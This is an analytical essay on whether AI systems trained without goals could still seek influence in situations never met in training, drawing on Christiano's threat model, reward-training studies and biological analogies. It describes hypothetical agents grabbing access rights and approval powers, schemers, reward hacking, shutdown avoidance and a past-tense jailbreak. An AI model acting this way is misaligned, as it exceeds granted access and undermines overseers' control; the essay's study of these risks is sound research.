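# Does influence-seeking without goals extend to opportunities never met in training?

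## What is influence-seeking without goals, and why might it stop at familiar situations?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, influence-seeking is behaviour that tends to increase a system's own influence, meaning how much the system, or some pattern within it, shapes later events, including its own continued use. A trading program gains influence when it comes to manage more capital, and an AI assistant in an office gains it when staff consult it on more decisions. Most of the worry is about systems that pursue influence on purpose. A less familiar worry is that a system could gain influence without anything in it aiming to. Training keeps behaviour that scores well, and some of that behaviour also happens to gain influence, so a system could end up with many influence-gaining habits that neither its developers nor anything inside it intended.

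One objection is that such habits should work only in situations like the ones that formed them, and that a system that exploits a new chance to gain influence must contain something that works like a goal. If the objection is right, a system without such goals is dangerous mainly in ways its developers could have observed during training. Otherwise, the absence of a goal is much less reassuring.

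### How training selects behaviour

A policy is the mapping from what a system has observed to what it does. In a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the text it produces next. Its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each continuation is.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with people's judgements, describes the basic loop. The policy writes answers to prompts from a training set, a second model scores the answers, and an optimiser changes the parameters slightly in the light of the scores. The loop often runs for thousands or millions of batches. Each change follows a rule of this shape:

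$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, w \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\alpha$ for a small positive step size, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The weight $w$ measures how good the outcome was. When it is positive the action becomes more probable, and when it is negative, less. (The name "gradient descent" comes from the same procedure with the sign reversed, as a descent on a measure of error.)

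For mathematics and programming, developers now commonly replace the scoring model with an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this as the standard way to train a language model further after its initial training on text. One popular variant samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the group doesn't change the model. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) makes the general point that a model that never samples a correct solution gives the algorithm no effective learning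 signal.

A pattern of behaviour is any regularity in what the policy does. Training selects a pattern when the updates strengthen it because the actions it contributed to scored well. In the basic set-up, the policy never observes its score, which is used only to update the parameters. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He gives the example of a trash-collecting robot. Reward for picking up trash strengthens the robot's routines for recognising trash, approaching it and putting it away, but need not teach the robot to value reward, or even tidiness.

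Reward training may produce more than habits. A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* pointed out that even a simple training algorithm with no model of the world may produce a policy that contains a more elaborate learning algorithm, which does model the world and optimise for reward. Turner's mechanism describes how training changes a system, but doesn't specify what kind of machinery results.

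### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the best-known account of influence-seeking in Part II of *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano begins with patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such patterns appear, they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back.

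Christiano treats machine learning as a new source of such patterns. Training tries out a huge number of policies and refines the ones that perform well. He expects it eventually to produce policies that understand the world in detail. Any influence-seeking policy that training happened to produce would then score well too, because doing well in training is "a good strategy for obtaining influence". Developers deploy systems that perform well, and a system has little influence unless it is deployed.

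Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They may be the more common kind, because a wide variety of goals would make influence useful, whereas the goal that the developers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training modifies successful policies a little at a time, and it may reach policies that do roughly the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to be useful. But if the policy's conception of the intended goal is still imperfect when influence-seeking does become useful, a slight increase in influence-seeking would be just as good a modification as a slight improvement in the conception. Christiano thinks influence-seeking would very plausibly appear by default, and that it might (though this is less likely) appear almost all of the time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

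He also does not think that testing is an easy solution. If developers give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. A more complex world also gives a system more ways to gain it. Here the argument begins to depend on an opening of a kind that training never contained. An opening is a chance to gain influence that a system could take in its present situation. The story ends in a sudden loss of human control, and no training run can have included a real one.

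The policies that worry Christiano in *What failure looks like* "adapt their behavior in order to achieve specific goals". They do well in training as a strategy, which describes a planner more naturally than a reflex. The talk of "patterns" and the comparison with organisms suggest a reading on which nothing needs to aim at influence, but *What failure looks like* does not assert that. Its examples include both a bacterium, which multiplies without any representation of multiplying, and a corrupt bureaucrat, who usually knows what the bribe is for. Christiano does say that the concern needs no detailed story about modern machine learning, and that the reasoning might be spread across a whole economy, but he is still describing sophisticated reasoning about the world.

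The version without goals is an adaptation of Christiano's argument. It replaces the strategy with a coincidence, in which some behaviour both scores well and gains influence, and training keeps the behaviour because it scores well. This assumes much less about the system, which makes it easier to believe. But it no longer explains why influence-seeking should carry over to a new opportunity, because a system acting out of habit can't work out what the opportunity offers the way Christiano's policies could.

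### Three ways to gain influence

Suppose a company trains a software agent to keep its servers running, and during training the agent learns to request broad access rights whenever a form offers them. Here are three things that might be going on inside the agent.

- **Influence is the goal.** The agent contains a goal-like representation of its own control over the servers. A goal-like representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and ranks actions by whether the system predicts that they will bring it about. The agent requests access because access is control.
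- **Influence is a means.** The outcome that the agent represents is running servers. It requests access because it predicts that access will help to keep them running.
- **Influence is a by-product of habit.** Training runs with broad access ended well more often, so the updates strengthened whatever produced the requests. The agent now ticks the box for broad access whenever it meets such a form. Nothing in it stands for control, and the ticking is no part of a plan for the servers.

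Only the habit is goal-free, because no goal-like representation of influence produces it and it is not a means to another goal that the system represents. "Goal-free" describes the influence-seeking, not the whole system, so an agent could plan its repairs carefully and still tick the box by rote, and the ticking would be goal-free.

The three agents behave alike on the company's usual forms, so a record of good performance in training may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose the administrator who approves access requests goes on leave, and a message asks which account should approve them in the meantime. Training contained nothing like this. The agent whose goal is control volunteers if it can predict what approval rights would give it. The agent whose goal is running servers volunteers only if it predicts that the rights would help with the servers. The agent with the habit sees no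 form or box, so it may do nothing. But its habit may be broader than it looked, closer to "accept any access on offer", in which case the message would trigger it too.

### The objection in steps

The argument that influence-seeking without goals must stop at familiar opportunities uses two more terms. A world model is stored information sufficient to predict the consequences of actions. Planning is choosing an action by predicting the consequences of each option at decision time and comparing them.

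1. Selection acts only on behaviour in the situations that the system met during training.
2. A goal-free policy is a stock of responses that fit those situations and others like them.
3. To exploit a new kind of opening, a system must rank its possible actions by their predicted effect on its influence.
4. Anything that ranks actions in this way is a goal-like representation of influence.
5. Therefore a system that reliably exploits new kinds of opening is not goal-free in its influence-seeking.

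Step 2 contains the coverage claim, that selected habits fit only situations like those met during selection. The word "reliably" in the conclusion allows for the possibility that a habit might gain influence somewhere new by luck.

The opening step has a long history in biology. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and tailor its behaviour to what that situation requires. Selection worked on ancestors, in the conditions where the ancestors lived. The mathematics of reward training has the same feature. *Beyond the Best Guess* gives the quantity that training tries to maximise as

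$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)]$$

which is the average reward $R$ of responses $y$ to problems $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. That collection is the training distribution: the range of situations, with their frequencies, on which the system trains. A situation outside it, or out of distribution, contributes nothing to the average. Even inside it, as the eight wrong answers showed, training cannot strengthen an action that the policy never tries. The first step is about as secure as anything in the subject.

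The coverage claim does not follow from the formula. Selection acts on behaviour in the situations met in training, but it does so by changing $\theta$, and the same parameters produce the agent's behaviour everywhere else. An update that reinforces ticking a box on Monday's form also changes how the agent would answer a message it has never received. The formula does not determine whether that change is large or small, helpful or useless.

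The evidence from biology is also mixed. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, uses the example of taste buds, which fitted a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit and now operate in one with cheap chocolate. Hunter-gatherers had nothing like chocolate, yet the old preference extends to it. But the preference does not correct itself. According to the LessWrong Wiki, people whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients do not begin to find lettuce delicious. So a selected habit can respond to something new while no longer serving the end that selection favoured. This is consistent with the objection, which holds that habits may still operate in new situations but gain influence there only by chance. A weaker and more plausible form of step 2 is that the further a situation lies from training, the less likely a habit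 is to fit it, whereas a system that plans can revise its habits as it goes.

It is also unclear which situations count as far from a language model's training. The model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people accepting promotions, making alliances and taking over from absent colleagues. An opportunity to gain influence that never appears in reward training may therefore still resemble thousands of passages the model has read. Lambert describes a penalty that many developers use to keep the model close to a frozen copy of its starting version, so that reward training does not move it too far from what it learned earlier, though many recent projects that train models to reason have switched the penalty off.

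Step 3 treats predicting and preferring as one ability, but an agent can predict outcomes without preferring any of them, as a weather model does with storms. An agent might have a world model good enough to predict what approval rights would allow it to do, without any state that ranks actions by how much control they yield. It needs some way to get from predictions to an action, but that need not involve ranking actions by influence. The agent might produce what a competent administrator would be likely to write in reply. Competent administrators often offer to cover for colleagues, so the agent offers, and its influence grows because it chose a typical reply. The objector can reasonably reply that the link between typical conduct and influence held in the training data and may fail in a strange enough situation. But this repeats the coverage claim, so step 3 adds no support if step 2 is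 weak.

Having a goal-like representation may be a matter of degree. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push toward particular goals without consistently applying one evaluation to everything, as a utility maximiser would. Exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every goal-directed thing that physically exists, including people, is a pseudo-agent, and pseudo-agents fall on something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and one that also controls the windows. At the other end is a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees.

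It is hard to say where along that line a goal begins, and whether step 4 could be false depends on the answer. If "goal" is only a convenient description of any system that keeps finding ways to the same result, step 4 is true by definition. The conclusion is then nearly empty, because it is only that people would describe systems that keep finding new ways to gain influence as having influence for a goal. A developer can't learn from this which systems will do so. Step 4 could be false if a goal-like representation is instead a particular state inside the system that stands for the outcome and does the ranking, since a system might take one new opening after another without any such state. The objection is reassuring only on this stronger reading.

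## What does success in training settle about behaviour in new situations?

Read literally, the coverage claim is false. A neural network computes an output for any input, so a trained policy's habits do not stop in situations it never met in training. A defender of the objection can still dispute whether the policy would respond competently to a new opportunity, and that depends on what is new about it.

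### Four ways for an opening to be new

The smallest change from training is a new instance of a familiar cue. For example, the server agent trained on one supplier's forms might meet another supplier's form, with the same box under a different heading. Habits often survive changes of this size, but not always. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense, a change a human reader would hardly notice, was enough to get round a model's safety training.

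An opportunity can also require combining familiar steps in a new way. Suppose the agent has learned to request access in some tasks and to schedule overnight jobs in others. If it requests access for a scheduled job, it may keep that access long after the original task ends, even though no training episode contained both steps.

Other opportunities involve an unfamiliar way to gain influence, but one whose effect could be predicted from general knowledge. For example, a cloud provider might introduce a "recovery contact" who can reset every other account. The agent has never seen this feature, but anyone who understands password resets can work out what the contact would be able to do.

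Finally, an opportunity may yield influence only if the system first acts against what training rewarded. Training rewarded the server agent for keeping the servers running. A migration would give it sole control of a new system but cause a week of outages, and all its habits incline it against that.

An experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the type of novelty can matter. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The 6,000 training problems came from six families, each exercising a single skill, such as handling a moving container or gravity. After training, the model solved 70–85% of new problems at the training level of difficulty. As problems from the same families got harder, its success rate fell to 50–75%, then 15–50%, then single digits. It solved 60–70% of problems that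 combined skills it had practised only separately, up from almost none before training. On problems with qualitatively new dynamics, such as starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path for ever, its success rate stayed near zero.

Reward training can therefore produce skills that combine in ways training never rewarded. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easy to combine in programming, because a solution to the combined problem can merge two pieces of simulation code. Transfer was weak on their earlier mathematics benchmark, *OMEGA* (2025), where combining skills required a new idea. The falling scores on harder versions are difficult to interpret, because they could reflect the problems' difficulty, their unfamiliarity or both. A larger model would also score differently. But in these results, trained behaviour does sometimes extend beyond the training distribution,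 though not always.

The objection seems strongest for opportunities that bring losses before any gain. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) analyses how a learning system discovers which actions bring reward. A common method is to take the action that currently looks best and occasionally pick one at random. If a reward lies behind ten losing steps in a row, with two actions available at each step and a random pick one time in ten, the system takes the losing action with probability 0.05 at each step. The probability of taking all ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. In general, Osband and colleagues explain, the time needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. Methods that look only one step ahead for useful information can do just as badly.

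Their remedy is for the system to pick at random one plausible estimate of how valuable its actions are, then act as if that estimate were correct. This can keep the system trying through a run of losses. Without some such method, a system is unlikely ever to reach the reward, and a goal-free agent would need to get the steps that lead there from another source.

### Openings that a model has only read about

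A language model could learn influence-seeking patterns from the text it was trained on, even if it was never rewarded for taking an opportunity to gain influence. People often write about sacrificing something now for a stronger position later.

Training text affects what models choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions. One action, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many purposes. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs, at about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

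Those questions had matching documents in the training text, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for a second set of questions. On this second set, the ordinary model and the one trained on extra documents about misbehaviour both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the one trained on documents about good behaviour. The effect of the documents about good behaviour therefore extended to new scenarios, unlike that of the extra documents about misbehaviour. The benefit of the good examples also persisted after further training as an assistant.

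These were answers to multiple-choice questions, and giving such answers is very different from taking over a server. But they fit the earlier suggestion that an agent could gain influence just by choosing a typical reply, in this case the one that the text it was trained on makes likely for an AI.

The route is unreliable because models often fail to use what they have read. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) discuss a well-known example in which a model that learns in training that X is Y's son may fail to answer that Y is X's parent, even though it makes the inference easily when the original sentence is in its context. They argue that networks apply specific information from training mostly when the current task cues it, explicitly or by association. Performance improved when they gave a model a retrieval system that put the relevant past experience back into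 its context.

A model may fail to act on information it has just worked out. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this a "knowing-doing gap" and illustrates it with an experiment in which Gemma 2 27B calculates how promising each option is and then chooses among them. A model that has read about recovery contacts may therefore accept that role when someone offers it in familiar words, but overlook the same power in a settings file under another name. An agent that can search its own notes would overlook fewer of these opportunities.

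### Many policies fit the same training record

Suppose that training completely determined a policy's behaviour in every situation it contained, but that ten yes-or-no decisions never came up. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer those ten, so 1,024 different policies have the same training record. With $m$ possible actions and $k$ unmet situations, there are $m^k$ such policies. The training record therefore doesn't determine which of them was learned, a problem called underdetermination.

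Something other than success in training must settle how a network behaves in new situations. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that many solutions fit the data any learner receives, human or machine, and that the learner's inductive biases select among them. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner settle on one solution over another that fits equally well. In a neural network, it can come from the architecture, the starting parameters, the training procedure, or whatever the network learned earlier.

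*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented this problem in practice in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. In each field, the same training procedure could produce predictors that did equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behaved very differently from one another in use.

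In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all of the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires them to nest properly, so that ")(" fails. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on the kind of data used in training. To see which rule each network applied, the researchers then tested them on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but didn't nest properly, where the two rules give different answers.

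Some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. For those with two or three layers, the outcome depended on the settings, the random seed and weight decay, which is a penalty on large parameters. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, so the networks did not all tend towards a single "simplest" rule.

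On the new strings, a few one-layer networks accepted anything that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have followed this rule on familiar data, because it misclassifies half of the invalid strings there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on data of the familiar kind. This matters for the idea that a system without goals is dangerous mainly in ways its developers could have observed, because a rule with no visible effect in training may still control what the system does in a new situation.

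In a language model, much of the bias comes from earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after further training on narrow data. The models' internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict how aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) found that training GPT-4o on a fictional chatbot's behaviour brought out more of the chatbot's characteristics when the model had first learned a description of it.

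Earlier training can also affect a model in ways that its visible behaviour doesn't show. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking (scoring well by defeating the purpose of a task) but didn't demonstrate it. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Realistic training as an assistant then removed the worst effects. In a further experiment, models went through training that left very little visible reward-seeking, and were then put in a toy environment that encouraged reward hacking. Those trained on the documents ended up with substantially more reward-seeking than the others. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, but it is an example of models that behaved similarly and yet differed in how readily they learned to seek reward.

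### Two models of the same patients

Goal-directed behaviour has this problem too, not only habits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer often can't predict what an agent will do somewhere new by asking what would serve its goal, even on assumptions that favour the observer.

They assume that the agent acts on a world model. (Separate theorems, such as those in *General agents contain world models* (2025), address whether capable agents must have one.) The model is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model, and the observer can see the utility it receives. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows from each decision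 in the training environment.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome, which is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, depends on the treatment and on a blood-pressure variable $Z$, which is 1 for 40% of patients and 0 for the rest. In training, treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, here called A and B, that match the training data exactly but make different predictions about these patients.

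| Probability of success | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With $Z$ fixed at 1, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With $Z$ fixed at 1, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| With $Z$ fixed at 1, full range that fits the data | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

An AI with model A continues to prescribe treatment 1, while an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. Both have the goal of patients doing well, and both performed perfectly in training.

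The ranges in the last row come from adding the contributions of two groups. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose $Z$ was already 1. Half of them do well on treatment 0 and all do well on treatment 1, so they contribute 0.2 to the total for treatment 0 and 0.4 to the total for treatment 1. Nobody has seen the other 60% with $Z$ at 1, so they could add anywhere from 0, if they all do badly, to 0.6, if they all do well.

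Bellot and colleagues define an agent's preference gap as the difference between the expected utilities of two decisions, according to the agent's own model. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the smallest gap that fits the data is the worst case for treatment 1 minus the best case for treatment 0, which is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment if the smallest gap in favour of the other were above zero. Both are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. The data still narrow the range of possible gaps a little, because without them both lower bounds would be −1.

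Theorem 1 turns this accounting into a general test. In the simple case where the outcome is 0 or 1 and the agent sees nothing else about the patient, an observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if there is some alternative $d$ for which

$$P_d(Y=1, z) - \left[P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\right] > 0$$

Here $P_d(Y=1, z)$ is the probability, when the agent takes decision $d$ in training, that the outcome is good and $Z$ happens to have the value $z$ that the intervention will impose. The first term is the worst case for $d$, and the bracket is the best case for $d^*$. Whenever the condition fails for every alternative, we can construct two world models, like A and B, that both fit the data even though $d^*$ is better in only one of them.

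If the decision doesn't affect $Z$, the test requires the advantage of $d$ in the familiar cases to be larger than the share of training cases that were unlike the new situation. In the medical example, the advantage is 0.2 and that share is 0.6, so the test fails by 0.4. If 90% of patients had already had $Z$ at 1, an advantage of just over 0.1 would have been enough. This gives some support to the weaker form of the coverage claim, that confidence should fall with distance from training, but the loss of confidence applies to an agent with a goal.

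Bellot and colleagues also vary the assumptions. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible preferences. If the agent learns that something about $Z$ has changed, but the change isn't specified, both bounds fall to −1 and the observer can't rule anything out. Uncertainty about the goal also widens the bounds. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well. The bounds then widen to −0.64 and −0.82, and if the relation between the AI's notion and the real measure is unknown, they return to −1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a similar result about goals. For some common kinds of behavioural data, two reward functions can be indistinguishable in training but differ without limit wherever actions have different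 consequences in deployment.

### What follows for each side

Even if the server agent has a real goal of control and a perfect training record, its behaviour in a new situation depends on its world model, and more than one model fits that record. If the agent believes that the right to approve other people's requests brings lasting control, it volunteers to cover for the absent administrator. If it believes that this right brings an audit and the loss of the access it already has, it keeps quiet. A system with a goal of influence may therefore not exploit a new opening, because it also needs correct beliefs about what the opening offers.

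The record is even weaker evidence about how a system will behave in new situations when its inner workings are unknown. A fitness-seeker (a system that aims at being selected), a schemer (one that seeks selection as a means to some further long-term goal) and a kludge (a collection of local drives and habits that together score well) may all behave alike in training. So if an agent gained influence in every test, someone who fears influence-seeking can't conclude that it will keep doing so in new kinds of situations, and someone who relies on the coverage claim can't conclude that it will stop. Nor can a developer whose agent turned down influence in every test conclude that it will keep turning it down in such situations.

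The possible continuations need not be equally likely. Bellot and colleagues prove what an observer can rule out using behaviour alone, but an observer who also knows how the agent learned, or can look inside it, may be able to rule out much more. In the parentheses experiment, attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones. The coverage claim is that training tends to produce responses too narrow to work anywhere new, which is a claim about inductive bias. Its defenders need evidence about what learners acquire, beyond a good training score.

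## Can simple rules work in situations they were not selected for?

Some organisms find food and avoid poison without anything that could count as planning, so they are a good test of whether selected habits can work in new situations. Biologists understand the mechanism best in two bacteria, *Escherichia coli* and *Salmonella*, which swim towards some chemicals and away from others, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

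### How a bacterium finds food

A swimming bacterium either runs, moving forward in a fairly straight line, or tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. It can't steer towards food, and it is too small to tell which of its ends is nearer the food. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that even in a gradient that bacteria climb readily, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by only about one part in 10,000. Bacteria also respond to solutions so dilute that only about 60 molecules would be near each end. That number would vary by about eight through chance alone, which is far more than the difference between the ends.

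Macnab and Koshland suspected that the cell compares concentrations over time instead. They built a device that moved *Salmonella* into a new solution within about a fifth of a second, so that the concentration changed abruptly but was then uniform. When serine, which attracts the cells, rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently for about 12 seconds. In both cases they gradually returned to normal.

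The cell's rule is therefore to tumble less when the concentration is rising and more when it is falling. Runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it, so the cell drifts towards the source. The experiment also made the rule misfire. After the jump in serine, the cells swam as if they were climbing a gradient, though there was none.

For this rule to work in both weak and strong solutions, the cell must keep resetting its response. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explain the resetting as integral feedback, a standard engineering method in which a controller adds up its past errors and uses the total to correct itself. A stripped-down version looks like this:

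$$a = a^* + m - c, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k\,(a^* - a)$$

Here $a$ is the cell's current tendency to tumble, $a^*$ is its normal tendency, and $c$ is the attractant's effect, roughly the logarithm of its concentration. The cell stores the running total $m$ as methyl groups, small chemical tags on its receptors (*Biochemical integral feedback control*, 2025). The constant $k$ sets how fast the total changes. Whatever the values of $k$ and $c$, the total stops changing only when $a$ equals $a^*$, so the cell always returns to its normal tendency when the attractant's concentration is steady.

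Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dm/dt = k(c - m)$. The total therefore follows the concentration with a delay, and $a - a^*$ is the recent level minus the present level. A doubling from 1 to 2 micromolar lowers the tendency to tumble by the same amount as a doubling from 100 to 200. Evidence from mutants supports this account of the memory. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that cells with defects in adding and removing methyl groups do not make short-term comparisons.

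Yi and colleagues argue that a cell needs some form of integral control to return exactly to normal despite large changes in its own proteins. (By control theory's internal model principle, the running total counts as a very small model of a constant disturbance.) The resulting rule has a very wide range. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, describe the system as sensitive to small relative changes over a broad range of background concentrations. A cell in a laboratory dish can climb a gradient that none of its ancestors met, as long as its receptors detect the chemical and have room for more methyl groups. However, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that returning to normal doesn't by itself determine how well a cell navigates.

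The cell does all this without a goal-like representation of food. The feedback restores a normal rate of tumbling, which is the same in a poor solution as in a rich one. The methyl groups record recent concentrations, but nothing in the cell predicts where a run will lead or compares a run with a tumble.

### What the rule responds to

A chemical that attracts bacteria is not always good for them. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews experiments from the 1960s in which Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest and ignores others that it digests extensively. Later researchers saw it swim towards glycerol, one of the chemicals Adler found it ignored. The bacterium's receptors respond to particular molecules, whether or not those molecules benefit the cell.

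Egbert and colleagues simulated bacteria that used a different cue and had no sensors for food. A cell tumbled more when its metabolism made more of a certain product, so it stayed where its metabolism was running well and wandered off where it was not. These cells gathered around food. When the researchers blocked the digestion of one of two foods, the cells left that food and stayed with the other. They also moved away from a poison. A cell whose receptors don't detect a poison can swim straight into it, whereas these cells would avoid any poison that slowed their metabolism enough. The simulation is a proof of concept, but it shows that a rule can work in many more situations when its cue is closer to what matters.

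Such a cue still has limits. When a second food was available everywhere, the simulated cells stopped looking for the first. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) compared three simple rules in a model where too much food was as deadly as too little. One rule held the food supply at a fixed level, and the other two responded to the state of the metabolism. Under each rule, cells died in some conditions that a cell could have survived, even though Egbert had chosen the best settings for each rule. Cells that switched between two of the rules survived in more conditions than cells using any one of the three alone, still without planning.

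### Targets that evolution never rewarded

Simulated evolution lets researchers control exactly what selection has and hasn't rewarded. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved small logic circuits whose fitness was the share of input combinations for which they gave the right output. One target was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Some populations had this target throughout. For others, the target changed every 20 generations, over 100,000 generations, but always consisted of similar parts. For example, EQ, which is true if its inputs match, might replace one XOR, changing the right output for 8 of the 16 input combinations.

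The populations with changing targets evolved circuits that had a separate module for each part of the task. One or two mutations could usually switch such a circuit to another familiar target. Populations with a fixed target needed about a dozen times as many generations.

Parter and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of population in equal numbers and set a target that neither had met. If their history made no difference, each kind would take over in about half of the runs.

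| New target | Runs won by populations with changing targets |
|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination, circuits | about 75% |
| Familiar parts in a new combination, folded RNA molecules | about 68% |
| One unfamiliar part, circuits | about 70% |
| Randomly chosen function, circuits | about half |

RNA molecules that had evolved under changing targets had no significant advantage when one part of a new target was unfamiliar. The circuits' readiness to change also eroded within a few tens of generations once their target stopped changing, even under slight pressure towards smaller circuits.

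The circuits still needed mutation and further selection on the new target, so these numbers don't show that they could solve new problems immediately. The closest parallel in machine learning is a network that learns a new task quickly with further training, rather than one that already behaves well when the task arrives.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) came closer to the second case in *How evolution learns to generalise*. They simulated a network of genes that turns an initial pattern of gene activity into an adult body, drawn as an insect with or without features such as forewings and antennae. Eight bodies formed a class, each built from a different combination of the same modules. Selection favoured three of them in turn. The researchers then froze the network's connections, gave it 5,000 random starting patterns and counted which bodies developed.

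The results depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network produced a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, only the first target appeared. At 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three other members of the class. Longer selection could also cause what machine-learning researchers call overfitting. In a similar run, the fit to the whole class improved at first and then worsened, while the fit to the three targets kept improving.

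Kouvaris and colleagues then penalised connections, which favoured networks with fewer of them. With a moderate penalty, the network produced all eight bodies, including five that selection had never favoured. With too high a penalty, it learned nothing useful.

This contradicts the idea that selection can only build responses to the situations in which it acted. But the random starting pattern determined which body developed, so the network had no way to match its potentially useful bodies to new environments. An organism or an AI system that meets a new situation needs a cue that triggers the right response, as well as the response itself.

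### When the cue misleads

Sunlight reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* explains that insects have long relied on this light to find the water where they feed, mate and lay eggs. Glass buildings and asphalt now reflect light in much the same way. Biologists call it an ecological trap when human activity breaks the link between a cue and what it used to indicate, and animals that follow the cue come to harm.

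*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes a river mayfly that is drawn to a bridge's lamps and to its asphalt road, which polarises the light it reflects. Any eggs the mayfly lays on the road dry out. The proposed remedy is a row of small lamps above the river, which should hold the swarm over the water, because even a fairly weak torch beam attracted mayflies near the brighter bridge lamps.

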